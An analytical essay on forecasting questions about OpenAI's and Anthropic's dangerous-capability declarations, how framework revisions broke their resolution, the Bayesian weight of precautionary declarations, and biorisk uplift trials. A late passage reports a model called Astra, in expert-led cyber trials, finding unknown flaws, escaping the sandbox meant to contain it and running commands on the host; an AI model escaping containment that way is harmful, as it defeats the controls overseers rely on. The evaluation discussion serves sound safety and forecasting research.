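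|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity: Medium or higher | 60% | Yes, because of deep research | Yes |
| Model autonomy: Medium or higher | 65% | Yes, because of o3-mini | Yes |
| CBRN: High or higher | 30% | Will be Ambiguous | Yes |
| Persuasion: High or higher | 40% | Will be Ambiguous | Not applicable |

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the four categories with three: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also stopped using the Low and Medium levels. It removed persuasion from the framework and said it would instead deal with it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its products in political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

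The cybersecurity and autonomy questions resolved Yes because of Medium ratings OpenAI had already given. It had rated deep research, its tool for long web searches, Medium in cybersecurity, and the reasoning model o3-mini Medium in autonomy. If OpenAI had released them a few months later with the same abilities, the Medium rating would no longer have existed. Forecasters who said Yes were probably right about the trend, but they also benefited from the timing of the releases.

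In their May post, Binksmith and colleagues expected the other two questions to resolve Ambiguous. The persuasion question in substance did, but Epoch AI, a research group that wrote up the results with the survey's organisers, lists the CBRN question as Yes. Epoch quotes the 2023 definition of High, which a model could meet by enabling anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a CBRN threat, and concludes that GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar".

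Three answers to this question are defensible. A literal reader would choose No, because OpenAI never reported a pre-mitigation score of High on CBRN by the deadline and had stopped issuing such scores. Someone who thinks the revision removed what the question was about would choose Ambiguous, or annulment in Metaculus' terms. To choose Yes, a resolver would have to accept OpenAI's new biological and chemical category in place of the old one, and "treating" a model as High in place of a score.

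Accepting the new category is reasonable because OpenAI made it narrower. A model that helps novices create a biological weapon also helps them create a CBRN weapon, so a finding of High under the new framework would also satisfy the old question. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model below High in biology and chemistry might in principle still have been High on nuclear weapons. The two definitions of High are also close, since one refers to people with basic training and the other to novices.

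Accepting "treating" as sufficient is harder to justify, because the question required OpenAI to report a High score and OpenAI had reported only a precaution. Epoch AI's wording goes further than OpenAI's, because it is a judgement about what GPT-5.2 can do.

The choice of resolution has a large effect on scores, even when no one disagrees about the models. The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The median forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.49 if the question resolves Yes and 0.09 if it resolves No. If it resolves Ambiguous, the forecast is not scored.

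It also affects the lesson people draw. Epoch AI presents the CBRN result as one of the survey's notable misses and attributes it mainly to respondents underestimating how much uplift language models could give non-experts. Some respondents surely did, but a respondent who expected OpenAI to apply the High safeguards as a precaution, without reporting a High score, would also have given a low probability and would have been right on both points. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, later reviewed her own predictions against the organisers' resolutions, including the disputed one, and concluded that she "did fine" on the Preparedness questions.

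Metaculus ran the same four questions separately, with fewer than ten forecasters on some of them. It resolved the cybersecurity and autonomy versions Yes. The community forecast on the CBRN version, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, fell from an early 40 per cent to 10 per cent, and it is unclear whether Metaculus, like the survey, ever resolved it Yes. Forecasters must have expected either that OpenAI's models would stay below High or that the resolver would insist on the old kind of score. The chance of an Ambiguous resolution wouldn't explain a forecast that low, because Metaculus doesn't score Ambiguous questions and forecasters can therefore ignore that outcome.

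A student group at Harvard also copied the persuasion question word for word for its own forecasting community, where ten people gave it 41 per cent before forecasting closed on 17 February 2025. Metaculus forecasters had put the original version at 15 per cent at one point. OpenAI removed the persuasion category about two months after the Harvard group's forecasting closed, when its forecasters could no longer update their forecasts. One such revision can spoil every copy of a question, so the copies are not the independent tests of forecasting skill they appear to be.

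### Anthropic's missing levels

In the weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3, forecasters began to ask about the levels above it. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) is about CBRN-4, the threshold for substantial uplift to a state weapons programme. It opened on 25 June 2025 and closes in 2036. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) opened a week later and closes in 2041. It covers AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, which is the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

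Metaculus also had a question on when Anthropic would reach ASL-4. Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4 [metaculus]* copied its background text, which lists CBRN-4, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 as the capabilities that might lead to the new level and notes that AI R&D-4 might not be enough on its own. Five traders put the probability at 50 per cent for the first half of 2028 and 48 per cent for the second half, which is inconsistent because the answers are cumulative and the later one cannot be less likely. With so few people taking part, these forecasts are weak evidence of what anyone expected, as are the Metaculus estimates.

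Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the new version dropped the system of safety levels and no longer mentioned the ASL-4 standards. It kept the ASL-3 label because Anthropic committed to maintaining at least those protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. It did not keep the levels that the forecasters had chosen.

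| Level in the question | Forecast | What replaced it in version 3.0 | Can the question still resolve on an Anthropic report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-4 | 16 October 2027 (3 forecasters) | Separate thresholds for novel and non-novel chemical and biological weapons; nothing for nuclear or radiological ones | Only if the resolver accepts the novel-weapons threshold as a substitute |
| AI R&D-4 | 14 August 2027 (2 forecasters) | No direct replacement | Only if the resolver decides that a model at the new research threshold has "surpassed" it |
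| AI R&D-5 | 22 February 2028 (2 forecasters) | A single threshold: compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Probably, if Anthropic reports it of an AI system |
| ASL-4 | 50% by the first half of 2028 (5 traders) | No higher safety level | Not on its literal wording, unless Anthropic brings the label back |

For CBRN-4, the novel-weapons threshold is the nearest successor, since the old definition gave novel weapons design as an example. But the argument that kept OpenAI's CBRN question resolvable is weaker here. It works only if any model that meets the new threshold would also have met the old one, which was about how much a model helped state programmes. Anthropic then revised the novel-weapons threshold again in May 2026 to match more closely the danger it had in mind. A resolver would have to compare the abandoned definition with the one in force on the day of the announcement.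 A resolver who refused to do so could leave the question open until 2036 and then conclude that the event had never happened, even if Anthropic had long before reported a model that could help a state build new weapons.

The AI R&D-4 question may have come close to resolving before Anthropic removed the level. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The rewritten policy, without AI R&D-4, took effect two weeks later. A model that meets the new threshold, which is based on how Anthropic had previously measured AI R&D-5, would not necessarily have met AI R&D-4. Level 4 required a model to do the whole job of a junior researcher, and AI might double the pace of progress by doing some parts of research extremely well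 and others hardly at all.

Another complication is that the Metaculus question is about when "an AI system" reaches the threshold, but it may be impossible to credit the required progress to one model. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling in the overall rate at which AI capabilities advance, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Progress of that kind depends on a company's whole research effort, including its staff and computers.

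Anthropic's November 2026 determination on automated AI research has already exposed this problem in a newer question from the forecasting company FutureSearch, *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*. The question has a deadline of 21 May 2027 and is meant to work without the ASL-4 label. It resolves Yes if Anthropic formally states that a model crosses any of its next-tier thresholds (for chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations or automated AI research) or if it activates equivalent safeguards. FutureSearch considers the November determination insufficient because it was about the company and named no model. That reading follows the wording, but it means Anthropic can declare that it has met a threshold while a question about that threshold stays open. And because activating safeguards is enough for Yes, a Yes would not show whether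 Anthropic had found that a model crossed a threshold or had only taken a precaution.

### Four kinds of failure

The questions failed for four reasons: hedged wording, confusion between safeguards and capability, changes to the scale, and the gap between training a model and disclosing its level. Forecasters could have anticipated some of these problems much more easily than others.

The hedge was the easiest to predict, because Anthropic's policy made a precautionary declaration likely to come first. That made an unhedged claim by the end of 2025 less likely than the activation of ASL-3 safeguards, and 72 per cent looks too high for it, even allowing for traders who believed that models were improving quickly. The confusion between safeguards and capability was harder to predict, because it depended on how one person would read the rules. One trader asked Mowshowitz in advance whether he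 would wait for Anthropic's judgement, but his answer turned out to be a poor guide to what happened.

It was fairly predictable that OpenAI and Anthropic would redraw their levels, though nobody could have known in 2024 or 2025 exactly how. Anthropic issued eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, or about one revision every four and a half months. At that pace, it would revise the policy more than two dozen times while the CBRN-4 question was open. Most of the revisions would be trivial, as several of the first seven were. But a single rewrite can remove the level, and Anthropic produced one within eight months of the question's opening. The Manifold market on whether Anthropic would announce an ASL-4 system by the end of 2025, which traders put at 7 per cent, avoided that problem because its deadline fell before the rewrite.

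From the start, the criteria for two of the Manifold markets depended on when the first ASL-3 model *finished training*, a date outsiders usually have to guess. That date matters to readers worried about danger, because a company can use a model internally, or have its weights stolen, before it tells anyone what the model can do. But even after the market creator settled on Opus 4 as the model, there was no agreed date to resolve to.

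In the market on the first system from any developer, the listed answers stopped at the first quarter of 2025. The creator resolved it to "Other" on 24 November, in effect judging that Opus 4 finished training after March. In the market limited to Anthropic, after the creator had named Opus 4 as the deciding model, traders gave only 16 per cent to "Other", 30 per cent to the first quarter of 2025 and 20 per cent to the last quarter of 2024. Both markets by then depended on when Opus 4 finished training, so their prices should have agreed. The creator planned to settle the second market by polling users for their best guess, which would produce an answer without making the date any more certain.

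The creator of the first market also waited six months before resolving it, in case somebody reported an older model that had reached ASL-3 sooner. The wait was sensible, but a developer could disclose such a model later still. Manifold's *When will there first be a credible report that an AI system* avoided both difficulties by using the date of the first credible public report, and traders put 76 per cent on the second quarter of 2025, when Anthropic made its announcement. They still had to decide whether a company that could not rule out ASL-3 had given credible evidence of it.

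## How strong is a precautionary declaration as evidence of the capability?

A precautionary declaration is usually weak evidence that a model has the dangerous capability, because a careful developer will make one even when it thinks the capability is unlikely. Its strength as evidence depends on how often the developer would make the same declaration about a model that lacks the capability. Nobody knows that rate, but we can calculate how strong the evidence would be under different guesses.

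### When a cautious developer declares

Suppose a developer has finished its tests and assigns a subjective probability p to the model having the capability. Applying the safeguards would impose a burden C. For ASL-3, Anthropic's burden included paying for extra computing to screen requests, running more than 100 security controls and sometimes blocking legitimate questions. If the developer skips the safeguards and the model has the capability, the expected harm is H.

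Suppose that the safeguards would prevent all of this harm, and that a developer who applies them says so. Applying them avoids an expected harm of p × H, so the developer should declare when p × H is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C/H.

Weather forecasters use the same rule to decide when to issue warnings. Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* illustrates it with Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 by running to help, a response costs $60. A wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent, and up to 90 per cent of his warnings could be false without any of them being a mistake.

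The actual share of false alarms also depends on how far above the threshold his credences tend to be. If every credence from 0 to 100 per cent is equally common, those above 10 per cent average 55 per cent, so only 45 per cent of the warnings are false. Roulston and Smith think a distribution in which high credences are uncommon suits rare events better. With the steepest such distribution they plot, about 80 per cent of the warnings would be false.

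C/H falls when safeguards cost less or the harms are graver. The developer then makes every declaration it would have made before, plus new ones about models it is less confident have the capability. Declarations therefore become more frequent, and each is weaker evidence of the capability. The figures below are invented. They assume that all credences are equally common and that the developer's credences are accurate on average, which makes the starting probability 50 per cent. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a declaration is if the capability is present than if it is absent.

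| C/H | How often the developer declares | Chance of capability after a declaration | Chance of capability after silence | Likelihood ratio of a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 90% | 55% | 5% | 1.2 |
| 2% | 98% | 51% | 1% | 1.04 |

Silence becomes rarer as C/H falls, but also more reassuring.

Costs probably fall with practice. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had implemented ASL-3 at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company", and once a company has built its filters and security controls, extending them to the next model should be cheaper still. Declarations at a higher level can cost more. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model, and OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet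 its stricter security requirements. If the harm is the same, a developer needs a higher credence to accept a higher cost. But the potential harm is also greater at the Critical level, so it isn't obvious that the ratio of cost to harm rises.

Roulston and Smith mainly studied what happens when false alarms make people stop responding. In their simplest case, a forecaster should then wait to issue a warning until the probability reaches about 58 per cent, even if responding costs almost nothing. This is close to the 60 per cent that the UK's severe weather service used for its early warnings. An AI developer has no such reason to delay its safeguards, which work whether or not anyone believes the declaration. But if it wants to persuade others, it has a reason to make declarations more sparingly. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a capability threshold would help it convince governments and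 other companies to act, but it conceded in 2026 that its own uncertainty had made "a weak external case".

### A worked example

Outsiders see the declaration but not the developer's credence. To infer from the declaration how likely the capability is to be present, they need a prior probability and estimates of how likely the developer is to declare if the capability is present and if it is absent. The numbers in this example are invented.

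Take a prior of 20 per cent. The developer makes a precautionary declaration with probability 0.95 if the capability is present and 0.35 if it is absent. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have the capability, and the developer declares for 190 of them. It also declares for 280 of the 800 that lack it. That makes 470 declarations, of which 190 concern a model with the capability. Bayes' rule puts the same calculation in one line:

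P(capability, given a declaration) = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.35) = 0.19 / 0.47 ≈ 0.40

The developer stays silent about the other 530 models, and only 10 of those (about 2 per cent) have the capability. Suppose the probability of a confirmed declaration is 0.5 if the capability is present and 0.03 if it is absent.

| What the developer does | Overall chance | Chance of capability afterwards |
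|---|---|---|
| Makes a precautionary declaration | 47% | 40% |
| Makes no precautionary declaration | 53% | 2% |
| Makes a confirmed declaration | 12% | 81% |
| Makes no confirmed declaration | 88% | 11% |

A precautionary declaration is weaker evidence than silence. The declaration has a likelihood ratio of 2.7, while silence favours the absence of the capability by 13 to 1. When the developer declares only confirmed capabilities, a declaration is stronger evidence than silence. It has a likelihood ratio of about 17, while silence favours absence by only about 2 to 1, because in this example the developer fails to confirm half of the capabilities that exist.

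Raftery (1996), in *Approximate Bayes factors*, describes such ratios as not worth more than a bare mention from 1 to 3, and as positive evidence from 3 to 20. On the older scale by Harold Jeffreys, on which Raftery based his, 17 would be strong. These labels are a poor guide to what a forecaster should do. A ratio of 2.7 falls in the "bare mention" range, yet it raises a 20 per cent probability of a dangerous capability to 40 per cent, which could matter a good deal to a government.

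A precautionary declaration that the developer never confirms is weaker evidence still. Suppose that every confirmed declaration in the example starts out as a precautionary one. The probability that the developer makes a precautionary declaration and never confirms it is then 0.45 if the capability is present (0.95 − 0.5) and 0.32 if it is absent (0.35 − 0.03). Given such a declaration, the chance that the capability is present is about 26 per cent, not much above the prior. This applies only after the developer has had time to finish its investigation. If it has stopped investigating, as it may once the safeguards are in place, the lack of a confirmation is weaker evidence that the capability is absent.

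The lack of a declaration also needs careful interpretation. The 2 per cent figure assumes that the developer has tested the model and would have made a declaration if it had found cause for concern. This was roughly true of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic tested and explicitly found not to need ASL-3. It may not be true of an unreleased model, because the developer may not have finished testing it, or may have found cause for concern and not published the finding.

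### Two forecasts that look inconsistent

In the example, a forecaster who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model has the capability should give a precautionary declaration a 47 per cent chance. The declaration is more likely than the capability because false alarms add 28 percentage points to the chance of a declaration, while misses subtract only 1. The same forecaster should give a confirmed declaration only a 12 per cent chance.

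Real forecasts have shown a similar spread. *AI and Biological Risk* gives late 2025 as the median date for models that can help novices acquire and use biological weapons, implying a chance of around 50 per cent by then. It also quotes platform forecasts of 65 per cent that OpenAI would report a High score on CBRN by the end of 2025, and 37 per cent that Anthropic would announce an ASL-3 system by then. Someone could hold all three views at once. The platform figures also reflect guesses about how the resolver would rule, since both companies had already taken their precautions when the essay appeared.

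Forecasters can expect a worse score if they answer a question about the declaration with their probability that the model has the capability. Suppose two forecasters agree that there is a 20 per cent chance the model has the capability, and agree about how the developer behaves. One enters 20 per cent on the declaration question, while the other works out the chance of a declaration and enters 47 per cent. If the declaration comes, the first has a Brier score of 0.64 (0.8 squared) and the second 0.28 (0.53 squared). If it doesn't come, the first does better, with 0.04 against 0.22. But the first forecaster's expected score is 0.32, compared with 0.25 for the second.

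A good score doesn't prove good judgement about the model either. A third forecaster might believe that developers declare a capability only when it is present, and that this model has a 47 per cent chance of having it. They would enter the same number as the second forecaster and get the same score, despite thinking the model more than twice as likely to be dangerous.

It is also hard to infer from a market price how likely traders think the capability is. If traders price a precautionary declaration at 47 per cent, and the developer declares for 35 per cent of models that lack the capability, the price implies a 20 per cent chance that the capability is present. That chance rises to 26 per cent if the developer declares for 30 per cent of such models, and falls to 13 per cent if it declares for 40 per cent. If it declares for 50 per cent, no belief about the capability is consistent with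 the price. Traders who disagree slightly about the developer's caution can therefore agree on a price while disagreeing widely about whether the model has the capability.

### Badly calibrated developers

The analysis so far assumes that the developer's credences are accurate on average, which is generous. If they are consistently too high, the effect is the same as lowering C/H: the developer declares more often, and each declaration is weaker evidence of the capability. A forecaster who knows about the bias can allow for it. If the developer declares for 60 per cent of models without the capability instead of 35 per cent, the probability that a declared model has the capability is 28 per cent rather than 40 per cent. If it declares for 20 per cent of them, the probability is 54 per cent.

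A developer that cannot tell models with the capability from models without it is a more serious problem. Its declarations would be equally common for both, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the declarations would provide no evidence about the capability.

Developers get little feedback on how good their judgement is. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out how much its models help with biology, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. In its guidance on interpreting evidence, the UK's Forensic Science Regulator asks experts who rely on experience to calibrate their judgement regularly, for example through proficiency tests. It is hard to see an equivalent for judging whether a model has reached CBRN-3.

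Some direct evidence of poor measurement comes from a different domain, automated R&D. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest probability employees could give to the model replacing an entry-level researcher within three months was "unlikely", defined as below 50 per cent. An employee who put the chance at 1 per cent would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 40. If the right threshold for a precaution is 10 per cent, the survey could not show whether employees who answered "unlikely" put the chance above or below it.

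Five of the employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and concluded that they had misread the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, although one never directly answered the question. METR doubted that employees are well calibrated on such questions, citing its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. Errors of this kind could lead a developer not to declare a capability when it should, which would make the absence of a declaration less reassuring.

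### When every model passes the tests

A test is saturated when models score so highly that it no longer distinguishes more capable models from less capable ones. If a developer must apply safeguards unless tests rule the capability out, saturation means it will almost always declare that it "cannot rule out" the capability. Suppose the chance of a declaration is 99 per cent if the capability is present and 90 per cent if it is absent. With a prior of 20 per cent, the overall chance of a declaration is 92 per cent, and a declaration raises the probability of the capability only to 22 per cent. The absence of a declaration would lower it to about 2 per cent, but there is only an 8 per cent chance of that.

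Anthropic calls this situation in biology a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them is not enough to show that the risk is high.

A developer can also respond to saturation by relying on judgement instead of declaring, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. According to the model's system card, it had roughly reached the scores set for ruling out AI R&D-4, so Anthropic relied on the employee survey and staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks to conclude that it was below that threshold. For CBRN-4, the model did better than Opus 4.5 on a range of biology tasks but was slightly less helpful to participants in an expert uplift trial, and still made critical errors. Anthropic ruled out that threshold too, though less clearly than it would have liked.

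These may have been the right decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed that Anthropic could release the model under ASL-3, but thought the system for deciding had broken down and that the formal tests were no longer very informative. Such decisions do make a developer's silence weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability. In the worked example, if a developer stays silent about 30 per cent of models with the capability rather than 5 per cent, the probability that a model has the capability despite the silence is 10 per cent instead of 2.

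So saturation can weaken either a declaration or the absence of one as evidence, depending on how strictly the developer applies its own rule. In the extreme case, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 whatever the expert observes. According to the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance, the method may then be unable to settle the question, and the expert should tell the client so.

### Old news and repeated news

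A declaration often summarises results that the developer publishes on the same day. A forecaster who has already raised their estimate because of the test scores shouldn't raise it again by the full amount because of the declaration. In the extreme case, a developer declares whenever a model scores above 80 per cent on a published test, and anyone who knows the score learns nothing more from the declaration. The probabilities of 0.95 and 0.35 should therefore be estimates of how the developer would behave *given* everything already public.

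Earlier announcements are public information too. OpenAI warned about its upcoming models in June 2025, and Fortune also reported the warning. Anyone who believed it should have revised their view then, so they had less to learn from the designation of ChatGPT agent a month later. Anthropic had also warned that its next models might well need ASL-3 when it released Sonnet 3.7.

Treating successive declarations by one developer as independent evidence is a similar mistake, because a developer will rarely drop a precaution for a stronger successor. If three declarations with a likelihood ratio of 2.7 each were independent, they would raise a prior of 20 per cent to 83 per cent, higher than a single confirmed declaration does. Even the wording can carry over. Anthropic copied its warning about the difficulty of ruling thresholds out from the Opus 4.5 card into the Opus 4.6 card. There is good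 reason to think a successor is more likely to have the capability, but that reason is its greater ability, not the repeated declaration.

Agreement between companies is stronger evidence than one company's declaration, though weaker than it seems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers took such precautions in 2025, and that substantial uncertainty remains about how much AI increases the overall risk. Anthropic and OpenAI both used SecureBio's tests, and Anthropic believes its policy encouraged others to adopt similar ones. If these shared tests overstate what models can do, the companies using them will tend to make the same mistake.

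### What outsiders cannot see

The best reason to take a precautionary declaration seriously is that it can reflect information that the developer has but leaves out of its published scores. METR saw unpublished material on Opus 4.6, including examples of the model's mistakes and details of how employees used it, and considered this "meaningful additional evidence" that the risk was low. This evidence was not enough by itself, and METR also relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating dangerous research.

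Astra is an example in the other direction. OpenAI based its precautionary declaration of 7 August 2026 on expert assessments and on internal evaluations from the previous few days. On 1 September it made a confirmed declaration, announcing that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra was the first model OpenAI had designated at that level.

By then OpenAI had much stronger evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also attacked a hardened browser, escaped the sandbox meant to contain such attacks and ran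 commands on the underlying computer.

Outsiders had little of this information in early August. They knew OpenAI had placed Astra's predecessor below Critical, and the declaration gave them good reason to think Astra was different. A forecaster who dismissed the declaration as routine caution would have missed the most useful public clue then available.

One such case is too few to show how often precautionary declarations turn out to be right. Google DeepMind withdrew its designation of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and Anthropic left the status of Opus 4 open. Each company was also judging its own earlier decision, mostly with evidence it had gathered itself.

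## Do independent tests agree with the declarations?

Outside evidence supports the declarations better in cybersecurity than in biology. In the largest laboratory trial so far, mid-2025 AI models did little to help novices complete the kind of work needed to make a virus, although written tests had suggested they might help a great deal. In cybersecurity, a UK government institute found a sharp difference between the model that OpenAI declared Critical and its predecessor.

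Little of this evidence is fully independent. Outside testers usually need a developer's help to use a model without its safeguards, and AI companies help fund some of the research. But in the studies that matter most here, people outside the companies designed the tests, graded them and drew the conclusions.

### The laboratory trial of summer 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 participants who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited them. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.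 They received safety training and a short course in using language models, but no protocols or help from staff. The people who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The tasks modelled reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive through three rounds of growth, assembling two plasmids (rings of DNA) and producing a harmless virus. Before the trial, the researchers registered completion of all three as their main measure of success.

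Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in cell culture came closest to significance, with success rates of 68.8 per cent in the AI group and 55.3 per cent in the internet group. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, that gap was larger and was significant. The AI group also got further before failing, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

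Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the fact. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range is just above the 2.53-fold improvement Anthropic had measured for Claude Opus 4 on written plans.

The lack of a significant result counts moderately against the capability. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, and the actual rates gave the trial much less power than they intended. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success and a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling. If AI made no difference, the trial had at least a 95 per cent chance of finding no significant effect. The result therefore favours "no effect" over a tripling by about 3.5 to 1 (0.95 / 0.27), but over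 a doubling by only 1.5 to 1 (0.95 / 0.64). A forecaster who had given a precautionary declaration a likelihood ratio of 2.7 might reasonably let the trial cancel most of it if they think CBRN-3 requires an effect as large as a tripling, though Anthropic's definition requires only that the help be significant.

The trial bears on some declarations more directly than others. From the first day, participants could use Claude Opus 4 with its safety classifiers switched off. They could also switch freely between it, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and OpenAI's o3, so the result describes the whole set of models, not Opus 4 alone. GPT-5 became available on day 28. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent during the trial, but the researchers don't list it among the models. ChatGPT agent scored about the same as o3 on most of OpenAI's tests, so the result is still some evidence about it.

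The study's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the main AI developers. The Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board. The funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The researchers also registered their main measure in advance and assessed samples blind, so the funding is unlikely to have produced the result.

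### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

When the results came out, a common explanation was that the models had enough information but the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain from laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation on the plasmid task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They work with SecureBio, which tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, and did the analysis with the research institute RAND.

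Participants had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 DNA fragments, pick a suitable method of joining them, and join them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials used the wrong combination of fragments in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 who tried something that could have worked, 12 (41 per cent) made both plasmids. The original analysis had made hands-on skill seem to be the obstacle because it counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the correct materials, but many of those 56 had asked for several fragments, with the correct ones among them.

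The models could have solved the selection problem on a computer, but they often got it wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better, so a new trial might find more uplift, which is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models.

If the models themselves recommended the wrong DNA, that is a poor reason to discount the result when judging the 2025 declarations. A defender of those declarations could previously say that Opus 4 had the relevant knowledge and the novices lacked the manual skill to use it. Wrong recommendations would weaken the case that the models could already give significant help. The thresholds concern what a person can achieve with the model, and the novice fails whether the mistake is the model's or their own.

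SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also argue, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial's results partly support this. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. If novices can learn a skill from videos, the need for that skill is a weak barrier to attackers, but an AI model that teaches it also provides less uplift.

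There is little other laboratory evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a small protein. Some had an AI reasoning model and the rest had only the internet. The pilot was too small to distinguish a useful model from a useless one, so it isn't evidence either way.

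### What the written tests show

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test supports the declarations more than any other written test. Its questions are about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment. Many include images, and the questions are meant to be impossible to answer by searching the internet. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent, even though they could search the internet and answered only questions in their own specialities. According to a post by a co-author of the Active Site trial (METR, 2026), o3 outperformed 94 per cent of the experts.

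Novices can also use the models' knowledge to give better answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices scored 5.1 per cent on the virology test with the internet alone and 27.7 per cent with language models, above the experts' average. Across all the tests in that study, accuracy rose from about 5 to over 17 per cent, a factor of about three and a half. The study reports a 4.16-fold improvement in accuracy, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

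AI multiplied novices' scores on written virology questions by more than five, but it made no clear difference to whether they finished the laboratory work. The written results weakly support the declarations, because a model that failed such a test would almost certainly be unable to guide a novice through the work, but one that passes may still be unable to. *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 with a newer model, similarly describes the virology test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from beginning to end.

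That asymmetry is central to Ho and Berg's (2025) review for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which examined eight developers' biological tests a few weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Models had already saturated most of the public ones. Companies gave so little detail about the private tests that outsiders could do little more than trust them.

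Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3. These conclusions are consistent because weak tests cannot rule out the capability. Their review therefore supports activating ASL-3 as a precaution but does not establish whether the models have the capability.

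The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, reported stronger signs of practical help. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that people without expertise who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, well above the value of 1 that would mean no effect. The best models also scored almost 90 per cent higher than human experts on questions about laboratory problems.

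The institute also reported that, in its internal studies, novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that heavier users were more likely to succeed. But in Hong and colleagues' trial, neither heavier use of the models nor uploading more images predicted success at cell culture. The institute's claim is hard to assess because it came without success rates, and heavier users may have been more determined. Consistent with Hong and colleagues' work, the institute found that models could retrieve DNA sequences from databases but still struggled to design whole plasmids, sometimes joining the sequences in the wrong order.

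These findings make it more plausible that some 2025 models were near the biological thresholds. They can't corroborate a particular declaration, because the AI Security Institute did not say which models produced them.

### Why the biological results diverge

Part of the explanation is that writing a protocol is different from carrying it out. An expert can often correct a partly wrong answer, but a novice may order the wrong reagent and lose a week. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks uplift studies as the strongest evidence for AI-enabled biological risk, above the question sets that SecureBio itself produces.

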